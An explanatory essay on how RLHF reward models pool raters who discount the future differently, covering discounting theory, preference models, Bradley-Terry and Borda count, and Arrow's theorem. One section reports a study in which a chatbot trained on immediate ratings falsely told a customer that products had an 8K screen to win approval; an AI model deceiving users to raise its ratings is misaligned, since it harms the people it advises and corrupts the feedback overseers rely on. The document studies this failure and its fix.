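# Aggregating conflicting long-horizon human preferences when training AI reward models

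## Background: reward models, discounting and consistency over time

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs or behaviour so that higher scores match what people prefer. Developers fit it to the judgements of many people, called raters, and then train the system to score well. Raters' preferences differ, including in how much they value future benefits. Suppose an AI assistant manages a household's budget for years, and its two owners, Alice and Bob, teach it by judging its plans. One plan pays for a holiday, worth 10 units of benefit now. The other repairs the roof, worth 15 units a year from now. Alice values a benefit one year away at nine tenths of the same benefit today, so the roof is worth 13.5 to her and she picks it. Bob values it at half, so the roof is worth 7.5 to him and he picks the holiday. Neither has made a mistake. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent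 Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives a similar example of a household robot with two owners and sees no reason to assume that they are equally patient.

An assistant that serves both owners needs a single objective that combines their valuations, called the pooled objective. A pooled objective can rank the same plans differently as time passes, even when each owner's ranking never changes. According to Millner and Heal's *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018), economists noticed this in the 1960s. Much of the theory still concerns families, firms and governments deciding when to consume something they own in common. Applying it to reward models requires some terms from both economics and machine learning.

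### From comparisons to a deployed system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of putting people's judgements into a language model. In outline it has four steps:

1. Raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, usually starting from a copy of the language model itself. The result gives any answer a single number. (The usual link between scores and choices is a formula called the Bradley-Terry model.)
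3. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, because the score is only a stand-in for what people want and training too hard against it gives bad results.
4. The developer releases the trained model to users.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this recipe, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside others such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

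The third step is described in terms from reinforcement learning. A state is the situation the system faces, an action is what it does there, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In Lambert's thermostat example, the state is the room's temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. This reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. A bonus for the third warm day in a row would not be Markov unless the state also included a count of consecutive warm days.

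The system's goal is to maximise the discounted return, which adds up the rewards r over all steps t and shrinks the later ones:

V = Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, usually between 0 and 1. If outcomes depend on chance, V is the average over the possible outcomes. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10 if γ is 0.9 and 2 if γ is 0.5. "Value" here means V, but Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that papers on RLHF also use the word for moral principles and do not always distinguish the two meanings.

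For language models, γ mostly does not represent the raters' patience. Developers usually set γ to 1, which means no discounting, and give one score to a whole answer, so that a prompt and its answer make up the entire episode. If Alice and Bob care differently about next year, the score already includes that difference. γ does matter when a system acts over many steps, but engineers often choose it for reasons unrelated to anyone's patience. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) lists some of these reasons, including that a discount factor allows for tasks that may end at an unknown time and makes learning more stable. A rater's discount factor and an algorithm's discount factor can therefore have different values, and the theory of pooling is about the raters' discount factors.

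### Three ways to discount

A discount function D(t) gives the weight a person puts on a benefit t periods away, with D(0) = 1. Three forms are most common in the literature, and a choice between 100 units at some date and 120 units a year later shows how they differ.

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's value by the same factor δ for every period of delay, so D(t) = δᵗ. With δ = 0.8 per year, 120 in a year is worth 96 today, less than 100 now. If both rewards are delayed by another nine years, the sooner one is still worth more today, at 13.4 compared with 12.9.

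Hyperbolic discounting, in its simplest form, multiplies the value of a reward delayed by t by D(t) = 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1 and t in years, 100 now is worth more than 120 in a year, which is worth only 60. If both rewards are delayed by another nine years, the later one is worth more, at 10.9 against 10. Moghimi and colleagues explain that this happens because the discount factor for one further step of delay rises from 1/2 at the start to 10/11 by step nine.

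Quasi-hyperbolic discounting multiplies δᵗ by an extra factor β for every reward that is not immediate, so D(t) = βδᵗ for t > 0. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, 100 now is worth more than 120 in a year, which has a present value of 79.8. If both amounts are delayed by another year, the later one is worth more, at 75.8 against 66.5, and this remains true for every longer delay.

In hyperbolic discounting, impatience declines gradually as a delay moves further into the future, while quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds extra impatience only for delays that begin now (Cheung, 2024). Psychologists tend to use the hyperbolic form and behavioural economists the quasi-hyperbolic one. Both produce present bias, which is greater impatience about delays that begin now than about equal delays that begin later. Preferences can therefore reverse as a distant date approaches.

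Exponential discounting has no such problem. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, consider someone who at date t compares a benefit at date s with one that comes τ periods after s. The later benefit's relative weight is δ^(s+τ−t) / δ^(s−t), which equals δ^τ. The decision date t cancels out, so the person makes the same trade-off whenever the choice comes up. They add that, conversely, if someone applies the same discount function at every date and never revises a trade-off, that function must be exponential. The condition that the discount function is the same at every date matters a great deal for groups.

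### Consistency, invariance and stationarity

Millner and Heal distinguish three properties that writers on this subject often conflate. The properties concern how a person values infinite streams of consumption. Let c and c′ be two possible futures, and let a be what the person consumes today. V₀ is the person's valuation today, and V₁ is their valuation tomorrow, after consuming a.

| Property | Definition | In words |
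|---|---|---|
| Time consistency | V₀(a, c) ≥ V₀(a, c′) exactly when V₁(c) ≥ V₁(c′) | A plan judged best today is still judged best when its later steps arrive |
| Time invariance | V₀(c) ≥ V₀(c′) exactly when V₁(c) ≥ V₁(c′) | The person ranks futures in the same way at every date of evaluation |
| Stationarity | V₀(a, c) ≥ V₀(a, c′) exactly when V₀(c) ≥ V₀(c′) | Judged from one fixed date, delaying two options equally does not change their ranking |

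Each definition must hold at every date and after every history, for every a, c and c′. For reinforcement learning, Moghimi and colleagues define time consistency as a property of policies, requiring that a policy that is optimal at the start remain optimal at every later decision.

The properties in the table involve only three rankings: today's ranking of futures that start today, today's ranking of futures that start tomorrow, and tomorrow's ranking of futures that start tomorrow. Each property requires a different pair of these rankings to agree. If two of the properties hold, all three rankings agree, so the third property holds too. Halevy (2015) proved this for single dated payments in *Time Consistency*, and Millner and Heal observe that it also holds for whole streams. A person can therefore violate none, two or all three of the properties, but not exactly one.

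Halevy also tested how often people do so. In the main experiment, economics students chose between $100 and a slightly different sum a week later. They made this choice twice in week 0, once with payments starting immediately and once with payments starting in week 4, and they chose again in week 4. These are the three comparisons in the table. Of 117 students, 41 satisfied all three properties and 24 satisfied none. The rest satisfied exactly one, and each of these patterns has a familiar explanation.

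Someone who resolves every Monday to eat fruit the next Monday, but always eats chocolate instead, has preferences that are time invariant but neither stationary nor time consistent. Their preferences are the same every week, but they choose differently for today than for a week ahead, so they never follow the plan. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which participants chose an unhealthy snack 51% of the time when choosing a week ahead and 83% of the time when about to eat it. In Halevy's experiment, 12 students satisfied time invariance alone, and only three of them deviated toward present bias.

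When a student runs short of cash, only stationarity still holds. A student with savings is willing to wait a week for an extra dollar, whether the week starts now or next month. When next month comes, her rent is due and she takes whatever she can get immediately. On any one day she treats near and far delays alike, but her preferences change from one day to another, so she doesn't follow her earlier plan to wait. Twenty-five students showed this pattern, and Halevy thinks an unforeseen need for money explains a good part of it.

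Distrust can lead a person to violate stationarity and invariance while remaining time consistent. For example, a student who doubts that the experimenter will ever pay takes $100 today over $105 next week. He would still choose $105 in week 5 over $100 in week 4, because an experimenter who is around to pay in week 4 will probably be around in week 5. When week 4 comes, he waits as planned. Fifteen students showed this pattern.

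A little under half of the students were time consistent, and about a third satisfied all three properties. They were first-year students choosing over modest sums, and their choices reflect trust and access to cash as well as patience, so I would not assume the percentages apply to raters.

Still, theorems about pooling commonly assume that raters discount exponentially and so satisfy all three properties, which most of Halevy's students did not. The problems with pooled objectives are more striking because they appear even under this generous assumption.

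In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to relying too heavily on time invariance. His example is a person who likes wine now and then but not two days running. She wants wine today but not in ten days, because she knows she will have some in nine. When the tenth day comes, she agrees with her earlier self, so she is time consistent. Yet she violates both stationarity and invariance, even though her tastes have not changed. Schwarz concludes that Halevy's framework implicitly assumes that the value of a thing on one day does not depend on what comes before or after it, although Halevy says that the paper imposes no such restriction. The logic of the three properties still holds, particularly in Millner and Heal's version, where valuations may depend on past consumption, but the example shows that time invariance does not simply mean having stable tastes.

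### Pooling, and what raters disagree about

Three terms describe how a rule combines raters. The Pareto condition holds if, whenever all raters agree on a ranking, the pooled objective agrees too. A dictatorial rule follows one rater whatever the others prefer. Utilitarian aggregation combines the raters' valuations by a weighted sum:

W = Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ

where Vᵢ is rater i's discounted return, computed with that rater's own rewards and discount factor, and wᵢ is the rater's weight. In the household, equal weights give the roof 13.5 + 7.5 = 21 against 20 for the holiday, so the roof wins. Give Bob 60% of the weight and the holiday wins, by 10 to 9.9.

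Variants of the Pareto condition differ in which raters must agree, and about what. Pitis uses a weak variant, which applies only when every rater is indifferent between two options, because a stronger one could force the pooled objective to match a sociopath's preference when everyone else is indifferent. The weak variant allows the opposite ranking in that case.

Raters can disagree about what is good. If Alice wants a garden and Bob wants a garage, their rewards in the formula differ. Raters can also disagree about what will happen, such as whether the roof will last another winter. Better evidence can settle that kind of dispute, at least in principle, but until it does, the weighted sum is harder to justify. Pitis notes that the classic argument for weighted sums, due to the economist John Harsanyi, assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities and fails when they do not. Finally,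 raters can disagree about how much delay matters, in which case their discount factors differ. Evidence about what will happen won't settle that disagreement, which causes the reversals that the theory of mixed discounting is meant to explain.

In practice the three are hard to distinguish. Cohen and colleagues list several reasons why people discount, including the chance of dying first, an inability to foresee the future, and pure time preference, which is caring less about a benefit merely because it is later. Suppose Bob thinks there is an even chance that he will move out within the year, and he cares about the roof only while he lives under it. He will halve the value of the repair even if he is not impatient, and his choice between the roof and the holiday will look the same as that of an impatient man who plans to stay.

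*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies a single agent acting for several people. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel. If they leave it alone, each earns $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million in the first year and earns $6 million in every year after that. They receive the same sums and expect the same results, and differ only in their discount factors, which are 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob. To Alice, expanding at once is worth $11 million and never expanding is worth $9 million. To Bob, the same plans are worth $2 million and $4.5 million. If each decided alone, Alice would expand immediately, while Bob would decide every year not to expand.

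## What raters' comparisons reveal about later outcomes

The hotel example starts from known discount factors, but a developer has only the raters' choices between responses, called labels. Two raters who agree about how good each outcome is can still give opposite labels if they discount the future differently. Suppose response A brings a benefit of 1 now and response B brings a benefit of 1.5 two steps later. A rater with a discount factor of 0.9 values B at 0.9² × 1.5 = 1.215 and picks it, while a rater with a factor of 0.7 values B at 0.7² × 1.5 = 0.735 and picks A.

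### Separating an outcome from its delay

Raters who disagree about the outcomes can also give the same label. Let b be the benefit of B's outcome when it arrives. A rater with discount factor γ picks B when γ²b is greater than 1, so a label in favour of B shows only that γ²b exceeds 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of choosing B depends on γ²b − 1, so more labels on the same pair would improve the estimate of γ²b but would not separate γ from b. A value of 1.215 for γ²b fits both a patient rater (γ = 0.9) who thinks the outcome is worth 1.5 and an impatient rater (γ = 0.7) who thinks it is worth 2.48.

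The difference matters once the timing changes. If B's outcome moves from two steps away to four, the patient rater values it at 0.98 and the impatient one at 0.60. If the outcome is immediate, they value it at 1.5 and 2.48. Training a reward model only on the original pair provides no basis for choosing between these predictions.

To separate the two parts, a developer needs comparisons in which the dates change and the outcomes stay the same. In the simplest case two are enough:

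1. Offer B's outcome now against varying amounts of A's outcome now, and find the amount at which the rater is indifferent. Neither outcome is delayed, so this amount is b.
2. Offer B's outcome in two steps against varying amounts of A's outcome now. The amount at which the rater is indifferent is γ²b.

The patient rater's answers are 1.5 and 1.215, and their ratio is 0.81, the square of 0.9. The impatient rater's answers are 2.48 and 1.215, and their ratio is 0.49, the square of 0.7.

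This calculation assumes that two units of A's outcome are twice as good as one, that the rater believes the delayed outcome will arrive, and that the rater discounts exponentially. Repeating the second comparison with A's outcome ten steps away and B's twelve steps away would test the last assumption, because a present-biased rater's ratio would then move closer to 1. Asking again later, as Halevy did, would show whether the rater's patience changes over time. Ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers lack this structure because the consequences of the two answers may differ in kind, size and timing at once.

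Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that language model training treats a whole answer as a single step. The answer's discounted return is therefore γ⁰r, or simply r, so every value of the discount factor γ fits the labels equally well.

### What raters might be judging

When a system acts over many steps, developers show raters short stretches of behaviour, called segments. How much of the future enters a label then depends on what raters make of the point where a segment stops. There are three main models:

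| Model | Quantity | Assumption about the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | Adds up the rewards inside the segment and ignores what comes after |
| Regret | V\*(s₀) − [Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V\*(s_T)] | Prefers the segment that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) | Adds up the rewards inside the segment and the rewards they expect to follow |

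Here s₀ and s_T are the segment's first and last states, V\*(s) is the return from state s under the best possible policy, and V(s) is the rater's estimate of the return from s. The regret formula is for deterministic tasks.

Partial return is the usual assumption, but it gives odd results. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost any reward, so partial return favours the first, though most people would favour the second. Similarly, if the household assistant spends its first month saving for the roof, that month contains only sacrifice. A rater who approves of it must be counting the future repair, and Alice will give that repair more weight than Bob will. In the second and third models, a rater's time preference affects the label through V.

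Knox and colleagues tested the first two models on people recruited online, who compared segments from a delivery game. The vehicle earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep and one or two for each move. Regret predicted the participants' choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it produced better driving.

They also proved that with unlimited labels from raters who judge by regret, a developer can recover a reward function and a discount factor that make the right policies optimal, even without knowing the discount factor beforehand. Labels from raters who judge by partial return don't guarantee this. Suppose a game takes away 1 point per step until the player reaches a goal. Giving the player 1 point per step instead would make the best player avoid the goal forever, but it would add the same amount to any two segments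 of equal length, so the labels would not change. The result about regret is still of limited use for pooling, because different combinations of rewards and discount factor can make the same policies optimal, and the recovered discount factor may therefore differ from the rater's own.

Regret also requires raters to recognise the best behaviour. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a rater who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. The rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, and so prefers a segment in which it moves left. A learner that assumes the rater knows the grid and judges by regret will conclude that something valuable is on the left. A learner that assumes the rater judges by bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to a mistaken V and still recover the right reward. Marklund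 and Van Roy prove that a learner can separate goals from beliefs in this way in general, provided that the rater judges each segment by the future they imagine following it.

The proof does not separate goals from impatience, however, because it compares futures in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1, which describes a rater who hardly discounts at all. For an impatient rater, V would combine what they expect to happen with how little they care about distant outcomes, the same ambiguity as in the product γ²b.

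### Fitting the raters to the model

A developer can try to make raters behave as a preference model assumes, instead of looking for the model that best describes them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They used a similar delivery game and first taught every participant how it awards points.

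The first method displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it. Between 39 and 43 people took part in each condition, and both displays moved choices towards the intended model. This is only a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function.

The second was to train people to calculate one of the two quantities themselves, with ten people per condition. This also worked for both models within the same game. When participants moved to a new game, the training still had an effect for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret was too tiring. They also note that untrained participants were already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

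The third way, which took the least effort, was to change the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where each path led, but its only significant effect was to move their choices towards regret.

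The results on wording are tentative because each condition had nine or ten people. The games also had no discounting, so they didn't test anyone's patience. Still, if asking about "immediate outcomes" makes raters look less far ahead, labels that seem short-sighted may reflect the wording of the question as well as the raters' impatience.

### Mistaking future value for immediate reward

If raters judge by expected future value and the developer assumes partial return, the reward model will record anticipated benefits as if they had already arrived. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), examines how much harm this can do. In their example, an agent moves between three states:

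- a common state, worth 0, which the agent leaves with a small probability ε at each step when it tries to
- an instrumental state, worth −1, where the agent can stay or move on
- a terminal state, worth a large reward M, which sends the agent back to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle lasts 17 steps on average and brings a penalty of 1 and a reward of 20. An agent that keeps cycling therefore averages about 1.1 per step, which is the highest average it can achieve.

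Suppose raters compare single moves from the same starting state and prefer the one that leads to the state with more future value. Marklund and colleagues prove that if a developer assumes partial return and has unlimited data, the reward function they learn will be the value function plus a constant. Relative to the common state, the instrumental state then scores about 16.8 and the terminal state about 18.9. By these scores, cycling averages 2.1 per step and staying in the instrumental state averages 16.8. The agent therefore stays in the instrumental state forever and gets an actual reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

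A much smaller error can also leave the agent stuck. If the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 1 instead of −1, and the wait in the common state averages 30 steps, cycling scores about 0.66 per step, while staying in the instrumental state scores 1. The example depends on the most rewarding state being hard to revisit and a merely useful state being easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems in more realistic environments, but their theorems about severe misalignment cover only this example. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) raises the same concern about raters who judge by regret.

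If a rater discounts later benefits, the same mistake can cause them to be discounted twice. The patient rater from the start of this section values response B at 1.215 after discounting its benefit, which is two steps away. If a developer stores 1.215 as the reward that arrives in two steps, an agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 will discount it again and value B at 0.98. The agent will then choose A, although the rater chose B and both use the same discount factor.

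This risk is smaller for a chatbot, whose single score is never added up over later steps. It is greater when a developer uses the same scores to guide an agent through a long task. Marklund and Van Roy recommend assuming that raters judge by bootstrapped return, partly because this is the safer assumption. A learner that makes it still recovers a suitable reward function if raters actually judge by partial return. A learner that assumes partial return when raters judge by bootstrapped return generally recovers a wrong one.

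### Judging after the consequences are known

A rater's estimate of future value can be wrong, and a system trained on such estimates can learn to cause such errors. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, there are three products, and only the chatbot can see their features. The customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable option.

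With standard RLHF, in which the rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did. In Liang and colleagues' alternative, hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what happens after the customer's decision, such as the discovery that the screen is not 8K, and the rater then judges the conversation with that knowledge. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so raising false hopes does not improve the chatbot's rating.

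They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
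| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so a developer who looked only at those would have no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

Hindsight corrects mistaken beliefs about what will happen, which are one of the three sources of disagreement between raters. It doesn't measure patience, and in this study the outcome was only minutes away. Over longer periods, it could remove patience from the label altogether, because once B's benefit has arrived, both of the original raters value it at 1.5, including the one who would not have waited for it. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the earlier impatience was an error or a preference the system should respect.

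### Language models as raters

In their training runs, Liang and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the rater in place of human customers. Using language models as raters is now standard practice, so the models' own discounting of later outcomes can end up in a reward model.

In one early measurement, GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums one to 60 months later fit a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Larger models' choices fit the hyperbolic curve better, although this comparison excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

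Later results are less consistent. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to choose between small sums at different dates, and told them in some prompts to be future-oriented and in others to be present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, adjusted their discount factors much in the intended direction. GPT-4o adjusted its discount factor in the opposite direction, and its answers to the same question varied widely. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several reasoning models, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the payment grew or the delay shrank.

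Measured impatience also depends on the method of measurement. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard 27-question test of hyperbolic discounting, in which a higher k means more impatience. The small model Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, against 0.013 for people. When the researchers varied the later payment in each question to find exactly where the model switched its choice, the average k rose to 0.076. When they asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. A slightly larger model, role-playing a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 that was available immediately.

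In a different test, larger models' choices depended less on the order of the options. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Some versions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the earlier payment could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 mostly picked whichever option was listed first, so it gave the same answer in both orders at most 6% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in both orders at least 94% of the time.

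Developers may also be able to directly adjust how strongly a model favors long-term outcomes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered the internal activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same technique to advice for users who must choose between money now and more money later.

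Even a model that answers consistently may discount delayed rewards at a different rate from the people it is meant to represent. On the 27-question test, the Claude and Gemini models had a discount rate (k) of 0.0016 per day, compared with 0.013 for humans. $100 in 100 days is worth about $86 today at the models' rate and about $43 at the human rate.

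## How a reward model pools raters who disagree

Whether the raters are people or language models, developers usually combine all their labels into one dataset and fit one reward model to it. The model's input includes the prompt and the response but not the rater's identity, so it gives a response the same score even if patient and impatient raters disagree about it. How developers fit the model determines how much each rater's preferences count, and the standard method amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count.

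### From labels to a Borda count

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores r(a) and r(b) of two responses into the probability that a rater prefers a:

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when the scores are equal. Let p(a, b) be the share of labels on a pair that favour a. Developers choose the scores that make the labels most probable, which means minimising this loss over all pairs:

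L = −Σ [p(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + p(b, a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))]

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the resulting scores rank options by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes an option wins against the others. The proof assumes that every pair appears equally often and that each option can receive any score. It can be put in three steps:

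1. At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For option a this gives Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), where both sums run over every other option c. The left side is the total share of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is a's total in the labels. The two totals match for every option, even where individual pairs do not.
2. Because σ is increasing, an option with a higher score has a higher predicted total.
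3. Predicted and actual totals are equal, so the option with the higher score also won more votes.

Suppose five raters compare three outcomes. X brings 1 unit now, Y brings 3 units at step one, and Z brings 4 units at step two. Three raters have a discount factor of 0.3 and two have a discount factor of 0.7, and each always picks the outcome they value more.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each impatient rater (0.3) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
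| Value to each patient rater (0.7) | 1 | 2.1 | 1.96 |
| Votes against the other two outcomes | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

X beats each of the others by 3 to 2, but Y wins the Borda count because all five raters prefer it to Z. If X's score is set to 0, the fitted scores are 0.31 for Y and −1.24 for Z. The model therefore predicts that Y beats X 58% of the time, although only 40% of the raters prefer Y to X. More labels from the same raters would not correct this error.

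Y is arguably the right choice here. The five raters' discounted values add up to 6.9 for Y and 5 for each of the others, so utilitarian aggregation also picks Y. But utilitarian aggregation and the Borda count can disagree. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everyone. Option a has by far the highest average value and wins a majority against each rival, but the Borda count favours b because 90% of people prefer it to c.

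No method can reliably recover average values from comparisons alone. Suppose two raters compare an option with an alternative they both value at 0. If they value the option at 3 and −1, its average value is 1, and if they value it at 1 and −3, its average is −1. In both cases one rater prefers the option and the other prefers the alternative, so the labels are split evenly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the fitted ranking matches average value when people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every option. Differences in patience violate this condition. All five raters value X at 1, but their valuations of Z range from 0.36 to 1.96.

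The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the three impatient raters claim to prefer Z to Y, the totals become 6 for X, 5 for Z and 4 for Y, and X wins, as they wanted.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options has some defect of this general kind. No rule can meet all of the following conditions:

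- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always returns a complete group ranking without cycles.
- It satisfies the Pareto condition on unanimous rankings.
- The group's ranking of a and b depends only on how individuals rank a and b. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- It is not dictatorial.

A reward model gives each response a number, so its ranking never contains cycles. When the scores are unrestricted, Bradley-Terry fitting also satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator, but it violates independence. Nobody in the example prefers Z to Y, yet Z affects how the model ranks X and Y. If the developer leaves Z out, only the comparison between X and Y remains, and X wins it by 3 to 2. Whether the reward model favours the immediate benefit or the delayed one therefore depends on which other responses are in the dataset.

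Changing the loss does not restore independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) compares Bradley-Terry with several other losses, including its own, and all of them violate independence. Arrow's theorem does not cover rules that use the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, such as the weighted sums in Harsanyi's theorem.

### Rewards built from features

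A reward model typically scores a response by taking a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response. This limits which combinations of scores it can give. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that when the features are held fixed, Bradley-Terry fitting can violate the Pareto condition, even with every rater's complete ranking. It can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to rank every pair as the majority does whenever those majority preferences form a ranking that the model can represent. The proof covers essentially any convex loss, including the hinge loss, so most of the standard replacements can fail in the same way.

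Discounting fits this framework well. If the features are the amounts of money a plan brings now and next year, a rater's weights are 1 and their discount factor. Suppose the same five raters compare four plans:

| Plan | Now | Next year | Value at 0.3 | Value at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loan | +$5,000 | −$9,000 | $2,300 | −$1,300 |
| Small loan | +$3,000 | −$6,000 | $1,200 | −$1,200 |
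| Tiny investment | −$5 | +$20 | $1 | $9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five raters prefer the investment to doing nothing, but the fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks doing nothing higher. It weights a dollar next year at about 16 cents today, which is less than any of the raters do. It also fails to reproduce the majority's ranking, which a weight of 30 cents would have matched exactly.

This happens because the model has only two weights to adjust. The raters disagree about the loans, which involve thousands of dollars, and fitting those disagreements largely determines both weights. The investment differs from doing nothing by a few dollars, so ranking the two wrongly adds almost nothing to the training loss.

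A more flexible model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that the Pareto condition can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. The proofs show that such failures exist but do not measure how common they are. Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that unanimity becomes rare as the number of raters grows, and they consider the condition more relevant when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace the raters.

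### When each comparison has one rater

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates so many of these conditions. They reach a more favourable result, that RLHF can satisfy pairwise majority consistency and also pick any option that beats all the others. According to Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, this result assumes that a single rater labels each comparison.

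The Borda count shows why. With one label per pair, every contest ends 1 to 0. If the labels on m options form a consistent ranking, the top option wins m − 1 contests, the next wins m − 2, and so on, so counting wins reproduces the ranking. The conflict in the earlier example arose because Y's 5 to 0 win over Z outweighed X's two narrow wins, which can't happen when every win is the same size.

However, the "majority" in this result is a single rater's label for each pair. If a randomly chosen rater labels each pair in the example, X wins both of its contests 36% of the time and Y wins both of its contests 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The reward model agrees with the recorded labels in the first two cases, but the outcome it ranks highest depends on which rater labelled which pair. A model that generalises across thousands of similar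 prompts averages over many such labels, so the margins of victory affect its ranking again, and it probably returns to the Borda count.

### Cycles and lost value

When majorities form a cycle, no single score can represent them. Dong and colleagues give an example in which each of three responses beats the next with probability 2/3. A Bradley-Terry model would need a score difference of log 2 at each step, for a total of 3 log 2, but the differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score. More detailed features can make this worse, because the model can then distinguish responses it previously treated as identical, and the new comparisons may contain cycles. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features.

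*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in a model with random preferences, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The number of raters matters much less. If very many raters rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is only about 9%.

If raters differ only in patience and each outcome arrives at a single date, a more patient rater is always more willing to choose the later of two outcomes. With an odd number of raters, the majority then agrees with the rater of median patience on every pair, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Cycles become possible when outcomes have benefits and costs at several dates.

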